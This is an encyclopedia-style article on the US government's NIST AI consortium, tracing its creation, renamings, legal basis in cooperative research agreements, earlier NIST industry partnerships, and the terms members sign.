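# Government-Convened AI Consortia: The US AI Safety Institute Consortium and Similar Bodies

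## What a government-convened AI consortium is

A government-convened AI consortium is a group of outside organizations that a public agency brings together for shared work on artificial intelligence. The agency invites members, sets the agenda and keeps the final say over results that carry its name. Companies, universities, nonprofit groups and other public bodies supply expertise, data and sometimes AI models, usually without pay. The largest example is run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. NIST first invited applicants on 2 November 2023, when the body was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). When NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026, the agency said it had brought together more than 280 organizations.

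NIST invited organizations to join through *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a two-page notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette. The notice listed nine tasks, including benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities and guidance on red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for harmful behavior or weaknesses). Organizations were asked to describe in a letter of interest what they could contribute. They could offer staff with knowledge of any of 17 fields, from AI fairness to economic analysis, or models, data, products, infrastructure, or rooms for visiting researchers and workshops. NIST did not promise to use any of it. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory shares staff, equipment and results with an outside party but pays it nothing.

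NIST set the consortium's tasks before it had any members, and it can change them. On the current application page, NIST warns that the activities may change with its own priorities and those of the US government. NIST had already used this form outside AI, convening a Genome Editing Consortium that works on ways to measure deliberate changes to DNA.

### Neighboring kinds of body

The members of an industry association pay for it, choose its board and decide what it publishes. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Microsoft also joined NIST's consortium, as the trade magazine Government Technology reported, but NIST, a public agency, picks that consortium's tasks.

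NIST expects the members of its consortium to run shared projects and help build the tests, whereas the members of an advisory committee only advise officials. The AI Safety and Security Board is an example of an advisory committee. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up the board, whose experts would offer advice and recommendations on the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

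Regulators can compel companies to act. In another part of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to have the Department of Commerce demand reports from companies developing the most capable models. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how it performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write the guidance for those tests, but the department had the power to demand the results.

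A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts standards through a fixed procedure of drafting, comment and voting. The consortium does not adopt standards, but some of its members help write preliminary texts that NIST calls zero drafts. According to NIST, these drafts go into a standardization process led by the private sector, so the consortium does not decide whether they become standards.

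### NIST and voluntary standards

NIST develops measurement methods and publishes guidelines based on them. It cannot license an AI system, forbid its sale or fine its maker. In the release that accompanied the 2023 notice, NIST senior adviser Jacob Taylor described the agency's job as helping industry understand how to manage the risks of AI products (NIST, 2023). Membership in the consortium does not imply NIST's approval. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* state that the agency does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product that members use in it.

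A voluntary standard is an agreed text on how to make, do or measure something, which organizations are not legally required to follow. NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, is a guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems. No law requires companies in general to use it either.

Voluntary documents can still become binding if a buyer writes them into a contract or a regulator writes them into a rule. Biden's order set out two such routes for the AI RMF. It directed Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, after which officials would take steps to make the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. It also directed the White House budget office to draw on the framework for minimum practices binding on federal agencies. The order is now defunct, according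 to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, so neither instruction stands. But the instructions show why companies might care about the wording of a voluntary document.

The Trump administration has put more emphasis on the voluntary part. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it" when discussing a government office that would check AI models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

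### Why AI is hard to measure

A laboratory can check its scale against a reference mass, but nobody has an equivalent standard for checking tests of whether an AI model is good at chemistry, let alone safe. A model's score depends on how the tester asks the questions and marks the answers.

Suppose two laboratories put the same 100 chemistry questions to the same model. The first sends only the question and accepts only answers that match the key exactly. The second asks the model to reason step by step, and a chemist accepts any equivalent answer. The first laboratory reports 62 percent and the second 81. Neither has made a mistake. To explain the 19-point gap, they have to combine one laboratory's prompts with the other's marking. If the chemist re-marks the first laboratory's answers and passes 74 of them, 12 points come from the marking rule and the other 7 from the prompts.

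Scores also vary by chance. If a model can answer a fraction *p* of all questions of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 100, that is about 4.6 percentage points, so a lead of three or four points over another model may be due to chance.

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) means checking both that a system meets its design requirements and that it suits its intended use. A medical chatbot might pass every examination question its designers set and still mislead a frightened patient who describes the symptoms badly. Testing for that requires people as well as questions. This is presumably why the 2023 notice lists psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, as a useful field, and why one of the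 nine tasks concerns how humans make sense of AI in different contexts.

In 2023, NIST held that the AI RMF could not be used properly without better ways to evaluate AI systems. It asked the consortium to help establish "a new measurement science", with techniques and metrics that are proven, scalable and interoperable. Interoperable methods would let one laboratory interpret another's results, as two chemistry laboratories can when they share a protocol. NIST has kept the phrase about a new measurement science in every later revision of the consortium's purpose.

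### How NIST came to announce the consortium

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days (until 26 July 2024) to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, a companion to NIST's guidance on secure software, guidelines for red-teaming, and an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm. It also called for test environments. On 1 November, at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, the US government announced an AI Safety Institute led by NIST. The consortium notice (88 FR 75276) followed on 2 November, and NIST described the consortium as "a core element" of the new institute.

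The order, as published in the Federal Register, mentions neither an AI Safety Institute nor a NIST consortium, though press accounts often describe it as directly commanding NIST to create the institute. Government Technology, for example, reported in February 2024 that the order "required" NIST to establish it. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because Biden did use the order to create the Homeland Security board, a White House AI Council, and a task force on AI in health by name. He gave NIST tasks and a deadline, and let the agency decide how to organize itself to meet them.

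At the consortium's launch, Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, credited "President Biden's landmark executive order" for the consortium. The first six of the nine tasks in the notice closely match jobs that the order gave to Commerce and NIST, and NIST wrote that the consortium would serve the order's priorities. The last three tasks (workforce skills, how people engage with AI, and the dependencies between the different organizations that build and use a system) have no obvious counterpart among those jobs. NIST gave the most accurate description when it called the institute and the consortium part of its response to the order.

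NIST cited only acts of Congress as legal authority for the consortium, namely the statute on CRADAs and provisions on NIST's own functions. The consortium therefore did not depend on Biden's order and has outlasted it. A president can also order the creation of a consortium. In June 2025 Donald Trump directed the Secretary of Commerce, through NIST, to establish one with industry at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence by 1 August (Federal Register 2025). Biden's order could have included a similar instruction.

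The starting date is also a little unclear. NIST first asked for letters by 2 December 2023 but eventually accepted them until 15 January 2024. NIST later said that work began that month, but Raimondo did not announce the consortium's creation until 8 February, when it had more than 200 members, according to NIST.

### The consortium and the institute

NIST created the consortium to support the institute, and for a time the two had nearly the same name, which has caused much confusion. The institute is a government unit with a director and staff. Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its first director in the same week that she launched the consortium. The consortium is a membership body that organizations join by signing an agreement with NIST. Their representatives keep working for their own employers.

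Consortium members develop methods for measuring AI in general, while the unit tests particular models under agreements with individual developers. Jane Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit is now also responsible for assessing foreign AI systems and representing US interests abroad.

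Both bodies have lost the word "safety" from their names since a new administration took office in January 2025. On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The Department of Commerce confirmed that CAISI remained inside NIST. The consortium kept its old name for almost another year.

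The unit's third name follows a change in the US executive branch's vocabulary. Since an executive order of September 2026, the branch has used "super intelligence" (SI) for what the statutes call artificial intelligence. The phrase does not imply superhuman ability. By 30 September, NIST had made it the heading of its general page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017). The abbreviation CAISSI appears in a news item of 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which the unit asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

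| From | Consortium | Government unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | (not yet announced) | US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) | US AI Safety Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | AISIC | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 29 May 2026 | NIST AI Consortium | CAISI |
| Autumn 2026 | NIST AI Consortium | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

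The consortium has only partly adopted the unit's new vocabulary. On its application page, updated on 20 October 2026, NIST still invites organizations to join the "NIST AI Consortium" but asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

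## How NIST worked with industry before the AI consortium

NIST had run shared projects with companies for decades before it published its AI consortium notice in November 2023. Two sets of rules shaped those projects. The first allows federal laboratories to work with outside organizations by contract, and NIST based the AI consortium's agreement on it. The second requires federal agencies to use standards written by private bodies wherever they can, so NIST usually convenes the people who write standards and leaves the final text to others.

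### The law on CRADAs

Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in October 1986 by amending a 1980 law on moving inventions from federal laboratories into use. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the joint work must be specified research or development that fits the laboratory's mission. Both sides can contribute staff, facilities and intellectual property, but only the outside party can contribute money. A consortium that needs federal money, as the chip makers' SEMATECH did from 1987, must get it another way.

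Much of the statute concerns inventions because a company has little reason to send engineers to a government laboratory if it cannot be sure of any rights in the results. A company keeps what its own employees invent alone, and normally gives the government a free and irrevocable license to use it. If a laboratory employee contributed to the invention, the laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive license for an agreed field of use. Multiple partners share the rights that a single partner would have had. These terms work well enough for three firms developing a sensor, but are less useful to 200 organizations that want to agree on a test.

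The secrecy rules matter more for AI. Officials may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that a partner shares. The laboratory's director can also withhold joint research results for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from a company. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend that to 30 years for information that could take that long to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. NIST can therefore promise a company more confidentiality under a CRADA than at a public workshop.

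Congress also required laboratory directors to give special consideration to small firms and to consortia that include them, and to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director should consider whether the foreign government lets American organizations enter similar agreements. These rules do not bar foreign partners outright.

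### The preference for private standards

The second set of rules comes mainly from the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, which also revised the CRADA statute. The act is usually dated to 1995, though it became law in March 1996. Under the act, federal agencies "shall use technical standards" from voluntary consensus standards bodies, as quoted in comments on the policy by TIA, a telecommunications trade association. These bodies are open to anyone with an interest in the subject and must consider objections before adopting a text.

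The Act turned an existing policy of the White House budget office into law. The office had set out that policy in Circular A-119, which it later revised to bring the wording into line with the Act (Federal Register, *OMB Circular A-119*, 1998). In the current version, which took effect in January 2016, the office describes reliance on private leadership as the government's primary strategy for developing standards (OMB 2016). An agency can still use something else if no suitable private standard exists, or if using the available one would be unlawful or impractical. The 2016 revision also gave agencies more room to use private standards developed outside a formal consensus process, because many commenters wanted that flexibility for emerging technologies.

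The same circular encourages government staff to join standards committees and vote. NIST can therefore bring its own measurements and drafts to a private committee, but an agency that imposes a NIST-written standard instead of a workable private one would have to justify the choice. The zero drafts that NIST now gives to standards bodies fit this arrangement.

### The smart grid panel

The closest precedent for the AI consortium in size is the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel. A smart grid is an electricity network in which meters, substations and appliances exchange data. In a 2007 energy law, Congress gave NIST the main responsibility for coordinating the protocols and model standards that would let equipment from different makers work together. NIST announced a plan in April 2009 and launched the panel in Denver that November.

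The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel started with more than 370 organizations in 22 categories, from appliance makers to venture capital, according to NIST's *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel Launched; Governing Board Elected*. Each category was to elect one member of the governing board, which would also include three members at large and the chairs of two committees, for a total of 27 votes. George Arnold, who ran the smart grid work at NIST, sat on the board without a vote, but he had to confirm its choice of chair, as NIST's *Governing Board of Smart Grid Standards Panel Announces Officers* explains. The board chose a manager from GE Energy.

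The first elections showed how hard it is to represent everybody. Nobody ran for four of the 22 seats, including the one for municipal utilities. The consumer seat went to a man from a Panasonic laboratory.

The panel's members identified missing standards, drew up action plans, and pressed existing standards bodies to fill the gaps, but the panel did not write standards itself. By the time its outside advisers reported, it had more than 750 member organizations and about 1,900 participants. NIST's *Smart Grid Advisory Committee (SGAC) Report* (2012) lists what they had produced in roughly two years, including a standard for meters that utilities can upgrade later, a data format that lets customers see their energy use, and three chosen standards for charging electric vehicles. There was also a Catalog of Standards, where utilities could look up which standards the panel considered relevant.

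The 15 advisers, who came from industry, universities and trade groups, praised NIST but said the membership was tired. Utilities and state regulators told them that too many organizations wanted their experts, that the pace was overwhelming, and that nobody had ranked the standards by importance. State regulators approve what utilities spend, so a utility that installed equipment to a new standard without their approval risked paying for it itself.

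Funding was also a problem. NIST paid the firm that administered the panel about $5 to 7 million a year, and a significant part of that came from the 2009 economic stimulus, according to the industry blog NettedAutomation's *SGIP will migrate to SGIP 2.0 in January 2013* (2012). In July 2012 the board voted to turn the panel into a self-financed legal entity, which its chair said members had envisioned from the start (Capkun (2012), in *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel transitioning to self-financed legal entity*). When the new nonprofit took over fully in April 2013, it had industry funding but still received NIST money under a cooperative agreement, a type of federal award that the CRADA statute expressly distinguishes from CRADAs. In 2017 it merged into the Smart Electric Power Alliance, a nonprofit with over 1,000 members that still maintains the catalog, according to NIST's *Smart Grid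 Interoperability Panel*.

### Cybersecurity

NIST developed its best-known cybersecurity document, a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, without a membership body. In February 2013 President Barack Obama ordered NIST to lead the work, giving it 240 days to produce a draft and a year to finish. NIST published a request for information on 26 February, received more than 200 responses and posted them publicly. It then held five workshops, choosing locations around the country so that people from many industries could attend.

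Adam Sedgewick, the NIST official who led the effort, said the agency had structured "the whole 240 days" to get as much public engagement as it could (Nextgov's *NIST cyber framework depends on you* (2013)). Staff published an outline in July, a fuller version in August, and a formal draft in October, then gave the public 45 days to comment on the draft (Federal Register 2014). They issued the final text on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order. More than 3,000 people had taken part, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

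The Cybersecurity Framework contains few new technical requirements. The 2014 version sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), broke each into outcomes, and pointed to existing standards for achieving them. An organization compares its current security with the security it wants and works on the difference. NIST has maintained the framework itself instead of handing it to a private body. It asked users about their experience within months of publication, held a sixth workshop, and issued new versions in 2018 and 2024, the latter adding a sixth function, govern. The framework is voluntary, but in 2017 President Donald Trump required federal agencies to use it.

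The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which NIST founded in 2012 with the State of Maryland and Montgomery County, works on a smaller scale and relies on contracts. NIST picks a practical problem, such as protecting patient records on mobile phones, and describes it in a Federal Register notice. Companies with relevant products send letters of interest. The companies NIST selects sign a CRADA and help install their products in the center's laboratory, where engineers assemble them into a working system. NIST then publishes a guide to the system's design and settings so that, for example, a hospital's security staff can build a similar one. Each project has its own group of companies, which has no reason to continue once the guide is out.

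The 2023 AI notice follows these steps closely, including the letter of interest. But a cybersecurity project addresses a narrow problem with perhaps one or two dozen vendors, and everyone can see whether the assembled system works. For AI, NIST used the same contract to cover nine broad tasks and hundreds of applicants.

### Reference samples and blind tests

The results of NIST's work have been easier to use when it had something definite to measure against, as in Genome in a Bottle, a consortium it has convened since 2012. Laboratories that sequenced the same person's DNA with different machines and software got different lists of genetic variants, and nobody could tell which list was right. NIST and its collaborators took DNA from one woman's cells, sequenced it with several technologies, compared the results, and recorded the variants they were confident in.

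In May 2015 NIST began selling vials of that DNA as a reference material. A laboratory can sequence the sample, compare its results with the published list, and count the variants it missed and those it reported wrongly. Laboratories that disagree can use the sample to find out which of them is wrong. The early lists left out stretches of the genome that were hard to read, so a laboratory could do well on the sample and still make mistakes in those regions. The consortium has since added genomes from other people.

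NIST has also run competitions that it scores itself. In the Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST and the Defense Department started in 1992, every team searches the same large collection of documents for the same topics. The collection is too large for people to read in full, so NIST pools the top-ranked documents from the participating teams and has human assessors judge those. NIST scores every team on the same judgments, and researchers can reuse the collection afterwards. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so the method can be unfair to a new system that works very differently from the old ones.

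NIST has tested commercial face recognition software since 2000. Developers now submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen and so cannot study in advance. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, so it can calculate error rates. It publishes them under each developer's name, which lets government buyers compare products. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that many of the algorithms falsely matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others.

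### How NIST made the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's first large AI project was more like the Cybersecurity Framework than like any of these measurement programs. Congress ordered the project in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 and gave NIST two years to complete it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) pointed out that the order came well before generative AI made headlines.

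| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper for public comment |
| March 2022 | First draft and second workshop |
| October 2022 | Second draft discussed at third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF 1.0 |
| 30 March 2023 | First complete version of the Playbook, a set of suggestions for using the framework |

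Anyone could comment on the drafts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework without signing an agreement or becoming a member. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. That is close to the number that later joined the consortium, though a comment letter takes much less effort than a research partnership. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) is the source for the dates.

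The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organizations should choose ways to assess the risks they have identified and track them over time. The framework does not include a test, a scale or a passing score. Open comment was a reasonable way to settle on vocabulary and good practice, since NIST could read the objections and revise the text, but it could not have measured how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. On the same day as the framework, NIST published a roadmap that included more work on testing and evaluation.

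### The working group on generative AI

ChatGPT had appeared while NIST was finishing the AI RMF, and many of the new questions were about systems like it. On 22 June 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a Public Working Group on Generative AI. Volunteers had until 9 July to fill in a form, and then worked in a shared online space. The Department of Commerce reported that the group had more than 2,500 members by April 2024.

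NIST gave the group three goals. It would first collect ideas for a profile, a guide to applying the AI RMF to generative AI. It would then support NIST's testing work, including a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer. Later it would look at how generative AI could help with problems in areas such as health and climate change. In practice the group covered only governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents. Most of the actions NIST recommended in the finished profile fall under those four topics.

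Members contributed to the text, but NIST kept control of it. In *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST said it would combine the group's work with responses to a separate public request for information. The acknowledgments in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) thank the group as a whole and name only eight people, all NIST staff or guest researchers. NIST's April draft called the group's process "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative", but by July NIST had dropped "consensus-driven". The shorter description seems fairer. Anyone could join by filling in a form, so it is hard to see how 2,500 volunteers could have established a consensus in the sense that standards bodies use.

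The group started four months before Biden's executive order, which made the group's main project, the profile, a legal duty with a deadline. NIST's editorial board approved the profile on 25 July 2024, one day before the deadline. In a slide presentation for the consortium, NIST's chief AI adviser put the framework, the working group, the order and the new institute on a single 2023 timeline (Tabassi, in *A USAISI Workshop*). The consortium thus continued an existing program, and NIST already had a large pool of interested people when it asked for letters of interest.

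### What AI evaluation lacked in 2023

The earlier projects seem to have benefited from having something to check results against, a deadline, a customer who needed the result, and someone to maintain it afterwards. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from a handful of well-known cases and NIST's less successful partnerships have left fewer records.

| Project | Reference | Deadline | Customer | Who maintained the result |
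|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart grid panel | Whether devices can exchange data | None for the panel as a whole | Utilities, if state regulators approved the cost | A private nonprofit |
| Cybersecurity Framework | None of its own | One year | Infrastructure operators, later federal agencies | NIST |
| Cybersecurity center projects | A working example system | Set by project | Security staff | NIST |
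| Genome in a Bottle | DNA with a published list of variants | None in law | Sequencing laboratories and test makers | NIST |
| Text retrieval and face recognition tests | Human judgments; photographs of known people | Yearly rounds for text retrieval | Developers and government buyers | NIST |
| AI evaluation in 2023 | No general one | 270 days for several guidelines | Unclear | Unsettled |

AI evaluation clearly had a deadline, but it lacked a mature method. A deadline worked well for the Cybersecurity Framework because most of the knowledge already existed and NIST had to collect and arrange it. Deadlines are less useful when the method is missing. Genome in a Bottle needed about three years to release its first sample, even though its problem was much better defined. Biden gave NIST 270 days, which was enough time to write guidance on red-teaming, but NIST could not be expected to develop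 a mature way to measure dangerous capabilities in that time.

The most serious gap was the lack of a reference to measure against. NIST acknowledged it in the 2024 profile, citing the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Some narrow skills could be scored with an answer key. But there was no equivalent of the photographs of known people for a question like whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, and an expert would have to judge each long answer. AI models also change, unlike DNA in a vial. A developer can replace a model within months and may train the next one on last year's test questions.

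NIST had solved part of that problem in face recognition by running the developers' software on its own computers with secret images. It had no comparable arrangement for the leading language models in 2023. Their developers mostly kept them on company servers, so sending in secret test questions would have revealed them to the developer. Unless the company agreed to special terms, NIST also could not be sure that the public would later be using the same model it had tested. A CRADA could in principle cover such terms, but only if the company was willing to offer them.

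It was also unclear who would use the results. Face recognition vendors wanted good scores because border agencies and police forces were buying the technology. In 2023 AI developers already tested their own models before release, and no large buyer insisted on a NIST method. Federal agencies could have become such buyers under Biden's order, but the next president could withdraw the order.

Private standards bodies could take over maintaining a written text, as the budget office's policy assumes. A secret test is harder to hand over because someone has to write new questions, pay experts to mark the answers and prevent leaks every year. NIST did that work itself in the older programs. Under a CRADA, it could lend staff to an outside body that took over a test, but it could not pay that body.

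## The agreement that members sign

An organization joins the consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. NIST drafted a single text for all members in December 2023 and posted a public evaluation copy. The application page, updated in October 2026, offers the current text only to qualifying applicants. Organizations that the law bars from signing CRADAs can take part under a separate agreement, so a few participants may have different terms. The clause numbers below refer to the 2023 text, which NIST amended in 2025 and 2026 after the change of administration.

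The agreement has much in common with NIST's template for the contract it normally signs with a single company, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). Like the template, it sets an undemanding standard of effort and is easy to leave. Its terms on publishing, inventions and amendments are quite different, probably because rules written for two parties would not work for more than 200.

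| Subject | NIST's ordinary template (2018) | Consortium agreement (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of work | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Publishing results | Either side can publish after giving the other 30 days to review | Members wait for NIST to publish everyone's results together, after a 30-day review |
| Inventions | Each side owns what its own staff invent | Public domain |
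| Amendments | Both sides must sign | NIST can end the membership of anyone who refuses |
| Leaving | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |

### Money and effort

Clause 3.5 sets a fee of $1,000 a year and also requires an intellectual contribution. The Federal Register notice that invited applications in November 2023 did not mention a fee.

A member that joined in February 2024 and pays $1,000 on joining and on each anniversary makes its fifth and last payment in February 2028, because the agreement ends on 15 January 2029. Membership therefore costs $5,000 over the whole term.

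The sums are also small for NIST. It counts about 280 members, and if all of them paid the $1,000 annual fee, it would collect $280,000 a year, or $1.4 million over five years. The total could be lower, since participants under separate agreements may not pay and the consortium started with fewer members. Under the CRADA provisions of the U.S. Code, a laboratory can use a partner's money to hire people for the joint work without counting them toward its staffing limit. Including benefits and overheads, $280,000 might pay for one or two specialists.

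NIST has charged far more elsewhere. Its *Flow Cytometry Standards Consortium* (2020) set a fee of at least $25,000 a year, or in-kind contributions of equal value, for a consortium on flow cytometry, a technique for counting and sorting cells. Twelve members paying that fee would bring in $300,000, more than the AI consortium could raise from 280 members. NIST's yearly payments to the administrator of the smart grid panel were roughly 18 to 25 times what the AI fee could raise. The AI consortium's low fee makes it easier for universities and small nonprofits to join, but it also means the consortium has to run on NIST's budget and members' staff time.

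That staff time is likely to be the larger cost. If a member sends a researcher whose time costs it $100 an hour, and she spends four hours a month on consortium work, the member gives up $4,800 of her time a year, nearly five times the fee. Work like this can be enough of an intellectual contribution, and a developer does not have to bring a model.

Under clause 3.2, members work on the basis of "reasonable efforts", which in contracts generally means that a party must genuinely try but does not promise to succeed. If a member agreed to have its staff label 500 chatbot answers and they finished only 200 because of a product launch, it could plausibly claim to have kept its side of the agreement. NIST uses the same standard with a single partner, and it would be hard to ask more of organizations that pay to take part.

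Clause 3.3 bars NIST from paying members, as the CRADA statute already does. A large AI company can send people from a safety team it already employs, but a consumer group has to take the hours from its other work or find a foundation to pay for them. The burden of taking part is therefore quite unequal despite the equal fee, and members that can contribute more hours will have more influence on what the groups write.

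### Who decides, and for how long

NIST divides members into groups to do the work. Under clauses 3.6 and 3.7, it has final authority over who goes into each group and over the groups' decisions. Members can discuss a question and vote on it, but the vote does not bind NIST.

This is a big change from the smart grid panel, where the NIST official on the elected board had no vote. NIST's control has a clear advantage in a body that includes both AI companies and their critics, because the companies cannot use their numbers or larger staffs to force through a weak test. But it also keeps critics from putting a subject on the agenda that NIST does not want there. Final authority under the agreement also passes to whoever the president appoints to run NIST and the Department of Commerce.

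NIST's authority covers the consortium's work but not the members' own businesses. NIST makes this explicit in its ordinary template, under which each party keeps sole control over its staff and operations.

The agreement ends on 15 January 2029 for all members, whenever they joined. That is exactly five years after NIST closed the first round of applications and five days before the next presidential term begins. Either side can end a membership sooner with a month's notice.

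### Confidential information

Clauses 4.1 and 4.2 limit the sharing of proprietary information, which in NIST's contracts means confidential scientific, business or financial information. Under NIST's usual terms with a single partner, for example, the partner discloses only what the research plan requires and marks it as proprietary, and NIST uses it only for that research. NIST does not have to protect information that it already had, that became public through no fault of its own, or that it developed independently.

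Confidentiality protection starts only once there is an agreement. NIST told applicants in 2023 to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, because it would not treat anything in them as confidential.

Limits of this kind protect companies mostly by discouraging them from sharing their secrets, which is sensible when competitors sit in the same meetings. But a developer's most useful knowledge about AI safety is often confidential, such as the results of internal tests, the questions that got past a model's safeguards, or the details of how it trained the model to refuse. If a developer withholds all of this, the consortium has to work mainly from published research and whatever its members' experts are free to discuss.

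Clause 4.1 also has an exception for the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. The exception does not cover trade secrets, so it probably matters most for less sensitive material, such as emails and meeting notes. On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organization, requested consortium documents containing words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". The request covered 1 January 2023 to 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. An organization that joined in 2024 to work on bias in AI systems may not have expected its correspondence with NIST to become a political matter a year later.

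### Silence until NIST publishes

Clause 4.5 has the largest effect on what the public can learn. Members may not disclose the results of the consortium's research until NIST has published the collective results of all members. They get 30 days to review the collective results before publication.

In an ordinary CRADA, the partner can also publish, after giving NIST 30 days to check that the paper does not reveal a trade secret or an unpatented invention. A consortium member has to wait for NIST to publish the results, and the agreement says only that NIST intends to do so. Suppose a university finishes its part of a project in June, but another member's part takes until the following March and NIST needs six months to edit the combined results. The university's researchers cannot publish for well over a year. This delay is a serious drawback for a doctoral student or junior academic, and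 it gives them a reason to do their best work elsewhere.

There are good arguments for publishing together. If several laboratories are trying out a new test, early announcements of their separate scores could mislead people, especially if they asked the questions in different ways. NIST can also check the figures and describe the method once. A company may be more willing to discuss a failed test if it knows a rival cannot announce the failure the next day.

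The rule is harder to reconcile with NIST's promise in the 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". NIST repeated the phrase in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), right before referring readers to the agreement for the terms on intellectual property. Perhaps NIST meant that any organization could apply, or that it would eventually publish the results. Neither would let an outsider follow the work as it happens. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, records of the consortium's meetings, goals and accomplishments were not public as of May 2026. Clause 4.5 explains why members would not have released results themselves, but it did not prevent NIST from publishing more.

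The rule seems to cover only research done for the consortium, so members can presumably still publish their independent work. But the two kinds of work may be hard to separate. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, announced that its AI safety working group would lead its engagement with the consortium. That group was already building benchmarks for language models. If its engineers improved a benchmark after a discussion at NIST, it would be unclear whether the improvement was a consortium result.

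The 30-day review is one of the few benefits that only members get. They see the results a month before NIST publishes them and can object to a sentence or point out a mistake. They probably cannot block publication, since NIST has the final word on the groups' decisions.

### Results about particular models

Under clause 4.6, the collective publication excludes results from testing specific models that may raise national security concerns. For example, NIST could publish a method for testing whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen, but leave out a named chatbot's score.

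A published score could show an attacker which model to use, and a detailed account of the test could show which questions the model answers. But readers need results on real models to judge whether a test is any good. If the method is published without those results, outside researchers have to repeat the work, and few have the expertise or permission to do so for weapons-related tests.

"May raise" is a low threshold, and NIST would presumably decide what meets it. The exclusion could cover much of what people most want to know about advanced models, including their hacking capabilities. However, NIST has arranged access to particular models through separate agreements with their developers, so clause 4.6 may have excluded little.

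### Inventions

Under clause 5.1, inventions that come out of the consortium's work go into the public domain, so anyone can use them without paying.

This reverses the usual purpose of a CRADA, which is to assure a partner of rights in the results. NIST's ordinary template gives the partner three months to take up its option of an exclusive license and six more to agree on terms. Consortium members give up that option when they sign. The statute also lets the government license a partner's invention to others in exceptional cases, such as an unmet need in health or safety, but the government does not need that power if nobody holds the rights.

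The arrangement makes sense for a body that develops tests. A measurement method is more useful the more people adopt it, and a patent would discourage adoption. The arrangement also avoids a nearly hopeless negotiation, because dozens of organizations may have contributed to a method and each could claim a share.

Companies, however, lose the main commercial reason for doing research with a federal laboratory. If an engineer has an idea for a valuable testing tool, her employer would do better to develop it outside the consortium, patent it or keep it secret, and sell it. Clause 5.1 therefore favors contributions that a company does not expect to profit from, such as advice, comments on drafts and work on shared vocabulary. It should matter less to universities and advocacy groups, which often want their work to be freely available anyway.

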